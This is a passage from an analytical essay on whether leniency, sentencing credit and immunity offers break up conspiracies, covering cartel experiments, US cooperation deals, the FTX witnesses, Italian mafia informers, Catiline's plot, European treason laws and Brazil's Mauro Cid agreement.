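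Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, removed another artificial feature by letting players chat harmlessly without being fined. Players were in groups of three, and a chat window opened automatically in every round after the first, so nobody had to vote for a cartel. A fourth participant played the authority, who read the chats after a report or a random check, which had a 10% chance of happening each round, and decided whether the players had colluded. This participant earned more for reaching the same verdict as a competition lawyer.

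The main results show no sign that leniency deterred cartels. After an adjustment for how serious each violation was, cartels existed in 34% of rounds with leniency and 32% without it, and average prices were nearly the same. Members reported 10 of 44 cartels with leniency and 4 of 32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 50 groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

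Andres and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments made leniency look too effective. Pressing a button takes little commitment, so many of the cartels formed this way were probably half-hearted and easy to break. Some were also easy to block, because one player could refuse. People who have to negotiate in conversation form fewer cartels, but they get to know each other, and small talk may help the cartel as much as the bargaining does.

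Neither study directly compared free and restricted talk, so other design differences could explain some of the contrast. In a 2019 experiment by Clemens and Rau, leniency still reduced the number of cartels when groups of four could chat freely, though the evidence was fairly weak. Their players didn't set prices, so they couldn't cheat by undercutting each other or build trust by keeping to an agreed price. Results depend so much on design that *Leniency experiments* (Law, Lai and Liu, 2025) reviews how well they apply outside the laboratory.

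### Excluding ringleaders

Clemens and Rau also tested a rule that barred the ringleader from leniency. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, cartels became more common under this rule. Hinloopen and colleagues add that it encouraged players to become ringleaders. A plausible reason is that players who volunteered to lead gave up leniency, which gave the others reason to trust them to stay loyal.

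Clemens and Rau's result suggests that excluding the ringleader from leniency can do harm in groups of four as well as in pairs. Bigoni and colleagues found in their first experiment that the exclusion left deterrence unchanged but raised prices. They consider this result very preliminary because they hadn't designed the experiment to study ringleaders.

### Lawsuits and a compensation fund

*Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterle, 2025) examined how victims' claims for damages affect leniency when conspirators can chat freely. The 118 participants in Besançon played in pairs, and every pair could apply for leniency. The overall detection rate was again 15%.

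The experiment compared four rules for damages. Under the first, victims could not claim damages. Under the second, each member paid half of the damages. Under the third, a member who reported paid nothing and the other member paid all of the damages. Under the fourth, a public fund financed by cartel fines paid the reporter's half.

| Who pays the victims | Rounds with a cartel | Decisions to report |
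|---|---|---|
| No damages | 27% | 30% |
| Each member pays half | 48% | 11% |
| The partner who didn't report pays everything | 59% | 13% |
| A fund pays the reporter's half | 35% | 18% |

Cartels became more common with damages, although Brisset and Peterle had expected damages to discourage them by making it more expensive to be caught. Cartels probably increased because a partner who would have to pay damages after reporting is less likely to report, and so is safer to collude with. The fund partly reversed both effects.

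Surprisingly, the third rule didn't help, even though it frees the reporter from damages and makes the partner pay them all. In this experiment, both members could report after seeing each other's prices, and if both did, each had only an even chance of avoiding damages. A player who reported could therefore still have had to pay everything.

These results are tentative because only 12 to 20 pairs played under each rule in the rounds that Brisset and Peterle used to measure cartels. The rise in cartels is statistically significant in simple tests, but the fall in reporting is significant only after adjusting for things like age and attitude to risk. An earlier experiment by Bodnar and co-authors found that damages reduced the number of cartels when players could only announce prices, and that this effect was much weaker when they could chat. This comparison is useful because both kinds of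 communication were tested in a single study.

### From students to committed colleagues

Hinloopen and colleagues note that professionals often, though not always, behave like students in experiments. The use of students is therefore probably a less serious limitation than the use of anonymous strangers. If a minute or so of typed chat can weaken the effect of leniency, years of working together should weaken it more. The experiments that allowed free talk are the better guide to a plot among committed colleagues, but even they may overstate how much an offer of immunity would do. The players also colluded for money rather than for a cause, so a monetary reward could buy their loyalty.

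The stakes were small, so leniency might work better or worse against real conspiracies than it did in the laboratory. In the second experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, the heavy fine of 1,000 points was worth €5. Leniency worked better with that fine than with a fine of €1, which suggests that it might work better still when the other conspirators face prison. But the gains from a serious plot would also be far larger, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at that scale.

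Most of these experiments also let players collude round after round, whereas members of a plot that ends after one attempt have fewer chances to build trust or take revenge. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier tested their idea of basing each offender's discount on the order of reporting, using short-term wrongdoing by groups. The discounts led players to race each other to report to the authorities. The students in Dijkstra and colleagues' experiment carried on in silence, but plotters could not do so once the authorities had exposed them.

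Reporting was unrealistically easy. In most of the experiments, a report guaranteed a conviction, and nobody could retaliate outside the game. A real insider may have to persuade officials to believe an extraordinary story, and may fear for their career or safety if they fail.

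## Sentencing credit for accomplices who testify

US federal courts give cooperation credit for most crimes that people commit together, including drug trafficking, fraud and murder. Accomplices have to help prosecutors first and usually learn how much credit they will get only at sentencing, often more than a year later. In most of the leniency experiments, by contrast, players knew exactly what a report would earn them.

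### From arrest to sentence

The former federal prosecutor Miriam Baer points out in *Cooperation's Cost* (2011) that mid-level drug dealers are much more typical cooperators than junior employees who expose a corporate fraud. Suppose federal agents arrest a man who drives cocaine between cities for a trafficking group. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend 121 to 151 months in prison for him, and the amount of cocaine triggers a statutory minimum of 120 months.

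The driver's lawyer arranges a first interview, known as a proffer. The driver usually signs a letter in which prosecutors promise not to use his words as direct evidence against him. But investigators can normally follow up what he tells them and use whatever they find. If he later goes to trial and tells the jury a different story, prosecutors can confront him with his earlier statements. Under some letters, they can do so even if only his lawyer contradicts those statements. A driver who confesses and then fails to get a deal has little hope of winning at trial. Baer thinks many defendants take the risk because the case against them is already strong.

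Prosecutors learn from everyone who seeks a deal, including the people they turn down. They also decide how many deals to offer, so defendants compete to be useful. This resembles the race for leniency, except that defendants can't get a marker to hold their place in line.

If prosecutors want the driver's help, they offer him a written agreement. He promises to plead guilty, tell the whole truth and testify whenever they ask. The prosecutors promise to request a lower sentence if they conclude that he has given substantial assistance, but they don't promise a particular sentence. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan also make cooperators disclose all their past crimes and plead guilty to the most serious, including any the government didn't know about. Judges there usually leave those extra crimes out when they calculate the starting point for the sentence.

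The driver pleads guilty, and the judge normally postpones sentencing until the driver has finished helping. He might record calls with his supplier, introduce an undercover agent to the group, or testify at a trial. If he testifies, prosecutors have to tell the defence about his deal, and the defence lawyer will ask the jury why anyone should believe a drug trafficker who is trying to get out of prison.

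Prosecutors then file a motion under guideline §5K1.1, which allows the judge to go below the recommended range. They have almost complete control over whether to file. In *Wade v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that judges can review a refusal to file only on narrow grounds, for instance if the prosecutor acted out of racial bias. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, so a judge can reward the driver's help without a motion, but can't go below the statutory minimum to do so.

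To let the judge go below the mandatory minimum, prosecutors must make a separate request under 18 U.S.C. §3553(e). Some first-time, nonviolent drug offenders can avoid the minimum another way, but suppose the driver can't. With only the §5K1.1 motion, the judge could reduce his sentence from 121 months to 120, so prosecutors can make that motion almost worthless by withholding the second request. With both, the judge could cut the sentence by 47.5%, the median reduction for drug traffickers in 2025, to about 64 months.

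The judge makes the final decision. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 5* (2025) lists five things to consider:

- how significant and useful the help was
- whether the information was truthful, complete and reliable
- what kind of help the defendant gave, and how much
- any injury or danger to the defendant or their family
- how promptly the defendant helped.

Judges should give substantial weight to the prosecutors' view of how much the defendant helped, but they don't have to accept the sentence prosecutors suggest. They can also keep their reasons secret to protect the defendant. The guidelines forbid a harsher sentence for someone who refuses to inform on others, but the driver could still get about five years more by refusing than by cooperating.

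Sometimes a defendant's help becomes useful only after sentencing. If police catch the driver's supplier eight months later and prosecutors need the driver to testify, they can ask the judge to reduce his sentence again under Rule 35(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Congress added this option in 1984 and extended it to mandatory minimums in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentences*. Prosecutors normally have a year from sentencing to file. They can file later only in limited situations, such as when the driver didn't learn the information until after that year.

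### Testimony the witness can't refuse

Prosecutors can also force an accomplice to talk. The US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, but a court can order them to testify if the government grants use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against them. Charles Kastigar refused to answer a grand jury's questions despite such a grant, and a judge jailed him for contempt. He argued that only complete immunity from prosecution could replace his right to silence, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The government can still prosecute a witness it has forced to testify if it proves that all the evidence it uses came from a source independent of the testimony.

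This is much stronger protection than the driver's proffer letter, which usually lets investigators follow leads from what he tells them. It can also ruin a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress forced Oliver North, a former White House aide, to testify on television about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The prosecutor eventually dropped the case.

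The authorities can compel testimony only from people they have already found. A reluctant witness can also answer narrowly or claim to have forgotten, and it's hard to prove that he remembers more. An accomplice who hopes for a lower sentence has a reason to volunteer information that nobody thought to ask about.

### How many people earn the credit

Federal courts sentenced 66,662 people in fiscal 2025, and 5,423 of them received a substantial-assistance reduction under §5K1.1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* reports the share as 8.2% of cases with adequate records. The share was 13.5% in 2008, by Baer's account, and 11.1% in 2016. It fell to 8.2% in 2020, then rose to 10.4% in 2022.

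The overall share of defendants who receive the credit depends heavily on which crimes prosecutors pursue. In 2025, immigration offences accounted for more than a third of all cases, and less than 1% of those defendants received the credit. Excluding immigration cases raises the share from 8.2% to about 12.7%. The overall share can therefore fall when prosecutors bring more immigration cases, even if other defendants cooperate as often as before.

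The next table shows how common the credit was for different crimes and how much it reduced sentences. The median cuts come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Extent of §5K1.1 Substantial Assistance Departures by Type of Crime*, which covers 5,283 of the 5,423 people.

| Type of crime, fiscal 2025 | Share of defendants who received the credit | Median cut in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery and corruption | 28.7% | 86.7% |
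| Antitrust | 27.8% | 100% |
| Money laundering | 23.5% | 62.6% |
| Murder | 20.5% | 54.4% |
| Drug trafficking | 19.5% | 47.5% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 13.8% | 70.7% |
| National defence | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Immigration | 0.8% | 44.6% |
| All crimes | 8.2% | 50.0% |

Crimes that people commit together tend to have the highest shares, as you would expect, since a defendant without accomplices has fewer people to inform on. The antitrust figures come from only five people. The national defence figure comes from 27, most of whom had illegally exported weapons or other controlled goods, judging by the guidelines that courts applied. Nobody was sentenced under the treason guideline, and the figure is weak evidence about spies or people plotting against the state.

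A defendant's chances also depend on where prosecutors bring the case. In North Dakota, 35.7% of defendants received the credit, compared with 2 of 504 (0.4%) in South Dakota. The two states have different mixes of crime, and some offices may prefer to reward cooperators later under Rule 35(b), but these figures exclude those later reductions. Even so, a conspirator trying to predict the reward for cooperating would get very different answers in the two states.

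### The FTX witnesses

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of customers' deposits. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged Bankman-Fried and four of his colleagues, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced all five in 2024.

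| Defendant | Position | Response to the charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder and head of FTX | Went to trial and lost | 25 years |
| Ryan Salame | Co-head of FTX's Bahamian subsidiary | Pleaded guilty, did not testify at the trial | 7.5 years |
| Caroline Ellison | Head of Alameda | Pleaded guilty and testified | 2 years |
| Nishad Singh | FTX's head of engineering | Pleaded guilty and testified | No prison |
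| Gary Wang | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Pleaded guilty and testified | No prison |

Bankman-Fried argued that he had made mistakes but had not meant to steal. His former colleagues could contradict him directly. Ellison told the jury she had prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet so he could choose one to show a worried lender. Wang explained how FTX's software allowed Alameda, unlike other customers, to withdraw money it didn't have.

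Salame's sentence was almost four times as long as Ellison's, although prosecutors had not charged him with stealing from customers. He admitted to making illegal political donations and running an unlicensed money-transfer business. Cooperation probably explains much of the gap, but the two committed different crimes, so it's impossible to say how much. Ellison's sentence was hard to predict. Her lawyers asked for no prison time, and Kaplan praised her cooperation, but he decided the fraud was too serious for her to avoid prison.

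All three witnesses made their deals after FTX had collapsed. Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty in December 2022, and Singh did so two months later. Singh testified that he had discovered in September 2022 how much customer money was missing. He confronted Bankman-Fried but stayed at the company and didn't go to the authorities. Much of the money was already gone by then, but a report could still have protected people who made deposits in the last two months before the collapse.

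### Why the credit usually comes too late

Singh's behaviour isn't surprising given the two-conspirator example from the economic models, in which the penalty is 20 and joint silence is worth 6 to each conspirator. If the state offers half off the penalty to anyone who confesses, instead of complete immunity to the first, a conspirator who reports keeps the 2 already earned but receives a penalty of 10, for a net payoff of −8. Reporting is then better only if the chance of betrayal is above 58%, compared with 29% under first-mover immunity.

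After an arrest, the same discount is much more attractive. The plot is over, so silence no longer protects any future profit. If the conspirator thinks there is a 70% chance of conviction, the expected penalty for staying silent is 14, while the penalty after confessing is 10. Confessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of conviction is above 50%.

A real discount is also less certain than the one in this example. A company that qualifies for antitrust leniency knows from published rules that it will escape prosecution. A cooperator usually ends up with a criminal record, and must trust prosecutors to file the right motions and then persuade the judge to reduce the sentence. People who already face prison may accept that risk, but it gives an undetected conspirator little reason to come forward. Cooperation credit is much better at convicting conspirators than at breaking up a plot the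 authorities don't know about.

Sentencing credit can help investigators break up a live conspiracy once they have caught one member. That member could go back to the group wearing a recorder, and the others could not easily tell that he had changed sides. This works less well against people who act only once. A drug gang that sells every week gives investigators time to persuade a member to cooperate and gather evidence, but plotters who are about to strike may not.

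As Katyal argues, fear of informers also makes gangs spend effort monitoring their members, but Baer points out that this has drawbacks for everyone else. A gang member under suspicion may commit more crimes to prove his loyalty. Gangs may also become smaller and compete harder. The price of cocaine in the United States fell sharply between 1980 and 1992 despite heavy policing, and some researchers think this was because the police had broken up the large cartels.

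### False testimony

A witness who expects a shorter sentence in return for useful evidence has a reason to invent some. In 1983 Italian police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after members of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples, accused him of dealing drugs for it. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, but an appeals court rejected his accusers' stories and acquitted him in 1986.

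In 1998 three American appeals judges ruled that promising a witness leniency broke the law against paying for testimony. The full court overruled them about six months later. If the ruling had stood, it would have ended a practice that federal prosecutors rely on heavily.

Smaller lies are probably more common than complete fabrications. Baer gives the example of a public employee who stole more than $100,000, admits to only $10,000, and offers to testify against four colleagues. If prosecutors believe her, they are more likely to choose her as their witness because she seems less guilty, and the judge will calculate her discount from a lower starting point.

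Careful prosecutors assume that cooperators will play down their own part, so they interview them repeatedly and compare their answers with documents, recordings and other witnesses' accounts. They know that defence lawyers will look for mistakes at trial. If they catch a cooperator lying, they can withdraw the deal and bring new charges. But other witnesses may also be lying to get deals, and investigators' questions can give away the answers they want. Some critics want the authorities to record every interview, so that the defence can see how a witness's story changed.

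These checks work best when there is plenty of other evidence. In the FTX trial, the jury could compare the witnesses' accounts with computer code, spreadsheets and messages. The checks work much less well when the crime was a conversation between two people and one of them is the witness. Many conspiracies begin that way, so there may be little evidence to support the first person to report one, even if the report is true, or to clear someone who is falsely accused.

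### Better deals for guiltier people

A driver in a conspiracy may know only the names of the people who load and unload his van. His boss knows the suppliers, prices and bank accounts, so the boss can offer prosecutors more information. The legal scholar Stephen Schulhofer called this the cooperation paradox, because the more guilty defendant can end up with the shorter sentence.

How often this happens is unclear. Baer cites a 1998 Sentencing Commission study that found the opposite pattern, with self-described high-level drug dealers receiving cooperation deals less often than low-level ones. But the study didn't test whether prosecutors had correctly judged who was more to blame, and federal judges were still raising the problem ten years later.

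Baer doubts that most cases fit prosecutors' common claim that they use little fish to catch bigger ones, because many criminal groups are small and informal, and investigators often can't tell who is in charge. Even the head of a small gang can earn a shorter sentence by informing on another gang.

Judges' discretion in sentencing partly addresses the unfairness. Ellison was probably the most important witness against Bankman-Fried, but she was also more deeply involved in the fraud than Wang or Singh, and she was the only one of the three to go to prison. A judge can take both facts into account, which isn't possible under a rule that gives complete immunity to whoever reports first, unless the rule excludes ringleaders. But discretion also makes the reward harder to predict, and so less likely to persuade anyone to come forward early.

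### Whether discounts encourage crime

Baer's main concern is deterrence. Cooperation makes the authorities more likely to catch and convict each offender, which she calls the Detection Effect. It also lowers the sentence that offenders expect if they think they can make a deal, which she calls the Sanction Effect. If the Sanction Effect is larger, rewarding cooperation encourages crime.

A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that without cooperation deals, an offender has a 20% chance of being convicted and sentenced to ten years, so the expected punishment is two years. Now suppose that cooperation raises the chance of conviction to 30%.

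| What offenders believe about cooperation | Expected punishment |
|---|---|
| There are no deals, and the chance of conviction is 20% | 2.0 years |
| 20% of convicted offenders get a deal, worth half the sentence | 2.7 years |
| 80% of convicted offenders get a deal, worth 70% of the sentence | 1.3 years |

The second row is much closer to the official figures than the third. In 2025, 19.5% of convicted drug traffickers received the credit, and their sentences fell by an average of 51.5%. Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 10% in a typical trafficker's expected sentence. To make up for the discounts, cooperation would then have to raise the chance of conviction only from 20% to a little over 22%. The same calculation for fraud gives a similar result.

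These figures leave out Rule 35(b) reductions, lighter charges, and accomplices whom prosecutors never charge, so the true discount is larger than 10%, though probably far below the 56% implied by the third row. But offenders act on what they believe, and Baer warns that many are too optimistic about getting a deal. A conspirator who knows everything about a small plot might reasonably expect to be the one prosecutors choose.

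Research suggests that offenders respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, which supports giving credit for cooperation. Baer thinks this may not hold if offenders expect to avoid prison completely. Prosecutors should therefore worry more about outcomes like Wang's and Singh's than about a drug dealer who serves five years instead of ten.

Raising the normal sentence would offset the discounts, but it would also widen the gap between the sentences of defendants who cooperate and those who don't, which would give defendants a stronger reason to lie. It might be better to make fewer deals and keep some prison time in most of them, although prosecutors would then have less to offer the witnesses they need.

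### Italy's mafia witnesses

Italy has provided some of the best evidence on whether these offers reduce crime. In 1991 it began offering shorter sentences to mafia members who helped prosecutors, and created a programme to protect them and their families that could also give them housing and an income. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* that the policy appears to have deterred mafia crime and helped prosecutors.

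Mafia informers had proved their value in court before the law existed. In 1969 a court tried 64 men from the Sicilian town of Corleone over a mafia war that had killed more than 50 people, and acquitted them all. Witnesses were frightened, someone had tampered with the evidence, and no mafia member testified. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a senior member of the Sicilian Mafia whose side had lost a later war, explained to the judge Giovanni Falcone how the organisation worked. His evidence was central to the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in 1987 with convictions for 360 of the 474 defendants.

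It's harder to show that the 1991 law prevented crimes. *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, uses murders because the police learn of nearly all of them. This avoids the main difficulty in research on cartels, most of which may never be discovered. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, began to fall a year later, and were down to 119 by 2007. By contrast, bank and post office robberies, kidnappings for reasons other than extortion, and murders in regions with little mafia activity all rose during the 1990s.

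The comparison with other crimes makes it less likely that a general fall in violence explains the change, but it can't separate the effect of the offer to informers from the effects of Italy's other actions against the mafia at about the same time. The 1991 reforms also increased sentences for mafia members. In 1992 the Mafia murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino, and the government responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and isolating mafia bosses in prison. Police captured the most powerful Sicilian boss, Totò Riina, in January 1993, and his successors preferred to avoid attention. Any of these could have reduced mafia murders without affecting bank robberies.

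Murders are also an imperfect measure of mafia crime. Several of the bloodiest periods came during wars between clans over new business, such as heroin. A fall in murders might mean that the mafia was weaker, or that one side had won.

The evidence on prosecutions is more persuasive. Acconcia and colleagues compared the number of cases prosecutors opened with the number of crimes the police reported to them. Informers in the programme talked to prosecutors, not the police, so their evidence should have raised this ratio. The ratio for mafia membership jumped in 1992 and later reached about two cases per police report. It stayed at around one for membership of other criminal groups, whose members couldn't get the same deal. More attention to the mafia after 1992 might explain some of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if informers were leading prosecutors to crimes the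 police had missed.

In the study's model, an accomplice under investigation weighs the punishment and revenge he would face for talking against the risk of conviction if he stays silent. Suppose he faces ten years in prison and has a 50% chance of conviction if he stays silent. Prosecutors offer to cut his sentence to four years, but he fears his former friends' revenge as much as three more years in prison. Talking is then as bad for him as seven years in prison, compared with an expected five years if he stays silent, so he'll talk only if he dreads the trial itself more than two extra years in prison. If witness protection reduces his fear of revenge to the equivalent of less than one year, he'll talk even if he doesn't dread the trial.

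The model also contains a version of Baer's Sanction Effect. A boss has to pay recruits enough to make up for the risk of prison, so a generous offer to informers makes recruits cheaper to hire. Acconcia and colleagues find that the best policy still reduces crime overall, because it makes the boss's conviction more likely. They also find that more accomplices joined the protection programme where courts were more effective at convicting mafia members, since a reduced sentence is worth little to someone who expects an acquittal.

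Despite these rewards, mafia members rarely came forward before they were under investigation, and many of the most powerful bosses never talked. Riina and others refused even after receiving several life sentences. Acconcia and colleagues also note that the programme attracted few members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, whose clans recruit mostly from their own families.

Their figures leave some doubt about that last point. The 'Ndrangheta accounted for about 12% of the informers in the programme in 2008, and courts in Calabria handed down 10% of Italy's convictions for mafia membership between 1982 and 2001. By that measure, its members became informers about as often as those of other mafia groups. But convictions depend on informers, so courts may have convicted few members of the 'Ndrangheta because its families kept quiet so well.

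## Offers to defectors in plots to seize state power

In the autumn of 63 BC, a noble named Catiline, who had twice lost elections for consul, Rome's highest office, was preparing to take power by force. His ally Manlius was raising an army in Etruria, north of Rome, while supporters in the city planned to set fires and kill leading politicians. The Senate made a public offer to informers, and the historian Sallust recorded the terms about 20 years later in *Catiline's War*. A slave who informed on the plot would get freedom and 100,000 sesterces, and a free man would get immunity for his part in it and 200,000 sesterces, more than 400 years' pay for an ordinary soldier. After Catiline left Rome to join Manlius, the Senate also offered amnesty to rebels who laid down their arms by a set date, unless they were already under sentence for a capital crime.

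According to Sallust, not one conspirator took up either offer. He blames a sickness of mind that had spread among the citizens like a plague, but more ordinary motives could explain it. Catiline had promised his followers the cancellation of their debts, public offices and the property of the rich. The reward was a fortune to a soldier, but it was only half the minimum wealth of a Roman knight and may not have covered an indebted senator's debts. The amnesty treated everyone who surrendered before the deadline alike, so nobody lost anything by letting others surrender first. Many of the rebels probably also expected to win. Many of those who had joined for plunder deserted a few weeks later, when they heard that the leading plotters in Rome were dead.

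### The people who did inform

Cicero, one of the two consuls that year, already had an informer in Quintus Curius, a conspirator who had been expelled from the Senate for immorality. Sallust writes that Curius was running out of money and began boasting to his mistress, Fulvia, about the riches he would soon have. She found out why and told several people about the plot without naming him. Soon after becoming consul, Cicero made Curius "many promises" through her, and Curius agreed to report on the others. When two conspirators arranged to visit Cicero at home and murder him, Curius warned him through Fulvia, and the two men were refused entry.

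Curius had been informing for months before the Senate offered a reward, so the offer can't have recruited him, but he may have tried to collect it. The biographer Suetonius, writing more than 150 years later, says the Senate granted Curius a reward for being the first to reveal the conspirators' plans. Curius then accused Julius Caesar of being one of them. Caesar showed that he had given Cicero information about the plot, and stopped the payment. If the story is true, Curius lost his reward because he had accused someone too powerful.

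The evidence that exposed the plot in Rome came from people the conspirators had tried to recruit. They were envoys of the Allobroges, a people from Gaul, who had come to Rome to complain about debt and greedy officials. A conspirator told them the plan and named the participants, adding some innocent men to make the plot look stronger. Sallust says the envoys weighed their debts and the hope of plunder against the Senate's greater strength and "sure rewards in place of uncertain hopes", and chose the Senate. A note in an 1899 edition of Sallust's *Catilinae Coniuratio* identifies these rewards as the ones the Senate had offered to informers. On that reading, the offer did work, but on people who had only just heard of the plot, had committed no crime that Rome was likely to punish, and owed the conspirators nothing.

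Cicero still needed proof. He told the envoys to pretend to join, and they asked the leaders for a sealed oath to show their people at home. Three leaders gave them one. A fourth, Cassius, made an excuse and left the city. As the envoys set out for Gaul, Cicero's men stopped them at a bridge and seized the letters. They also seized Titus Volturcius, a conspirator travelling with them. Volturcius denied everything until the Senate promised him a pardon. He then gave a full account, but he had joined only a few days earlier and knew little more than the envoys. The letters mattered more, because each leader had to admit before the Senate that the seal was his. Sallust reports that the Senate later voted rewards to Volturcius and the envoys and had five conspirators executed.

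The next informer was Lucius Tarquinius, whom guards had reportedly caught on his way to join Catiline. He too offered to talk in return for a pardon. His story matched Volturcius's, except that he also said Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, had sent him to urge Catiline on. Some senators found this incredible. Others believed it but thought Crassus too dangerous to provoke, and many had business ties with him. The Senate voted that the testimony appeared to be false and ordered Tarquinius held until he revealed who had told him to lie. Sallust lists several suspects, including Cicero, and doesn't choose between them. He also reports that two of Caesar's enemies tried to bribe Cicero to have a witness falsely accuse Caesar.

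An offer of pardon can attract false accusations against political rivals, and an authority that fears false accusations may also reject a true one. This problem is worse in a plot against the state than in a cartel, because the people an informer names may be powerful enough to influence what happens to the informer.

### Laws that spare a plotter who reports in time

Several European countries now have permanent offers of this kind in their criminal codes. Article 480 of the Spanish code (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1995) exempts from punishment anyone involved in a rebellion who reveals it in time to prevent its consequences. The French *Code pénal* (Legifrance, 2022) has a similar rule for plots against the institutions of the Republic, and another for people who have already attempted the attack. Austria has "active repentance" rules for high treason (JUSLINE, *§ 243 StGB Tätige Reue*)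 and for preparing it (JUSLINE, *§ 245 StGB Tätige Reue*). Germany's equivalent is section 83a of its criminal code.

| Law | Crime | What the plotter must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, article 480 | Rebellion | Reveal it in time to prevent its consequences | No punishment |
| France, article 414-3 | Plotting a violent attack on the institutions | Reveal the plot before any prosecution, and make it possible to identify the others | No punishment |
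| France, article 414-2 | Attempting such an attack | Warn the authorities, so that they can prevent it and identify any others | No punishment |
| Austria, sections 243 and 245 | High treason, or preparing it | Give up voluntarily and, if others are involved, prevent it | No punishment |
| Germany, section 83a | High treason, or preparing it | Give up voluntarily and avert or greatly reduce the danger that others will continue, or prevent the crime | The court may reduce or waive the punishment |

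The Spanish, French and Austrian exemptions are automatic once a plotter meets the conditions. A German plotter has to rely on the court's discretion, as an American company did before 1993 when it confessed to taking part in a cartel. Spain is more generous to rebels than to gangsters. A member of an ordinary criminal organisation who leaves it and helps the authorities may get a lower sentence if the judge agrees, but the judge must exempt a rebel who meets the conditions. This makes sense, since a government can still prosecute a gang after its crimes, but may not survive a successful rebellion.

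None of the five rules in the table is limited to the first person to report. If six French plotters went to the police together, all six could claim the exemption. Plotters still have some reason to hurry, because they can't reveal what the authorities already know. Another Austrian provision, JUSLINE's *§ 247 StGB Tätige Reue*, comes closer to first-mover immunity. It protects a member of a secret association hostile to the state who voluntarily tells the authorities everything they know about the association and its plans, while these are still secret and before the authorities learn of the member's own guilt. Once one member has told the authorities everything, it is hard to see how a second could qualify. But a plotter can't secure first place with a marker, as a cartel member can, and can't be certain that nobody else has already reported.

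Austrian and German law normally grant leniency for treason only if the plotter stops it or, in Germany, at least makes it much less likely. Reporting the plot is not enough by itself. A general whose troops are essential to the plan can easily meet this requirement, but a clerk who has seen one document may only be able to call the police and hope they act. Both countries therefore also grant leniency to someone who makes a serious effort to stop a plot that then fails for another reason.

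Ringleaders can qualify for the Spanish exemption and for the French one for plotters. French law is much harsher on the leader of an insurrection that has already begun. The sentence is normally life, reduced to a maximum of 20 years if the leader helps the authorities stop the violence and identify the others. A leader in France therefore has much more reason to report a plot early than to cooperate once the fighting starts.

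Spain also punishes soldiers who know of a planned rebellion and don't report it immediately. They can go to prison for two to three and a half years, even if they have no part in the plot. Anyone who tries to recruit soldiers therefore gives each of them a reason to inform, whether they accept or refuse. In Germany, it is a crime for anyone to conceal a plan for high treason.

These laws mostly concern plots that involve violence. Rebellion in Spain requires rising "violently and publicly", and the French provisions on plots refer to violent acts that endanger the institutions. In 2019 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the leaders of Catalonia's attempted secession of sedition and other crimes but acquitted them of rebellion, because it found that the violence had not been a real means of achieving independence. A group that took control of a government quietly might commit many crimes but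 not the one that carries the exemption for defectors.

No famous coup plot seems to have ended because a member claimed one of these exemptions. This is weak evidence that the exemptions don't work, since coup plots are rare in these countries and a government might keep an early report secret or deal with it without a trial. But it also means that claims about how the exemptions affect plotters rest almost entirely on theory.

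### Mauro Cid's agreement

The clearest modern example of a deal with a coup plotter comes from Brazil. President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to prosecutors, he and his allies then planned to use an emergency decree and the armed forces to stay in power. The heads of the army and air force refused to join, and Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

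Lieutenant-Colonel Mauro Cid had been Bolsonaro's aide and handled many of his messages and meetings. Police arrested him in May 2023 in a separate case about forged vaccination records. He made a cooperation agreement with the federal police, and Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the case, approved it that September, more than eight months after Lula took office.

Like the accomplices who testify in American courts, Cid had to persuade the authorities that he was honouring his agreement. In March 2024 a magazine published recordings in which he complained that investigators wanted him to confirm a story they had already decided on. Moraes sent him back to jail for several weeks. In November 2024 police announced that they had found evidence of a plan to assassinate Lula, his running mate and Moraes, which Cid had not told them about. He kept his deal after giving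 Moraes more information, including about General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's former running mate. Police arrested Braga Netto the following month and accused him of trying to find out what Cid had told them.

Defence lawyers argued that these changes made Cid's testimony worthless. Brazilian courts can't convict anyone on a cooperating accomplice's word alone, but prosecutors also had draft decrees, messages and the testimony of the two commanders who had refused to take part. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted all eight defendants.

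| Defendant | Position under Bolsonaro | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jair Bolsonaro | President | 27 years and 3 months |
| Walter Braga Netto | Minister and running mate | 26 years |
| Anderson Torres | Justice minister | 24 years |
| Almir Garnier | Head of the navy | 24 years |
| Augusto Heleno | Chief security adviser | 21 years |
| Paulo Sérgio Nogueira | Defence minister | 19 years |
| Alexandre Ramagem | Head of the intelligence agency | 16 years and 1 month |
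| Mauro Cid | Aide | 2 years, in an open regime |

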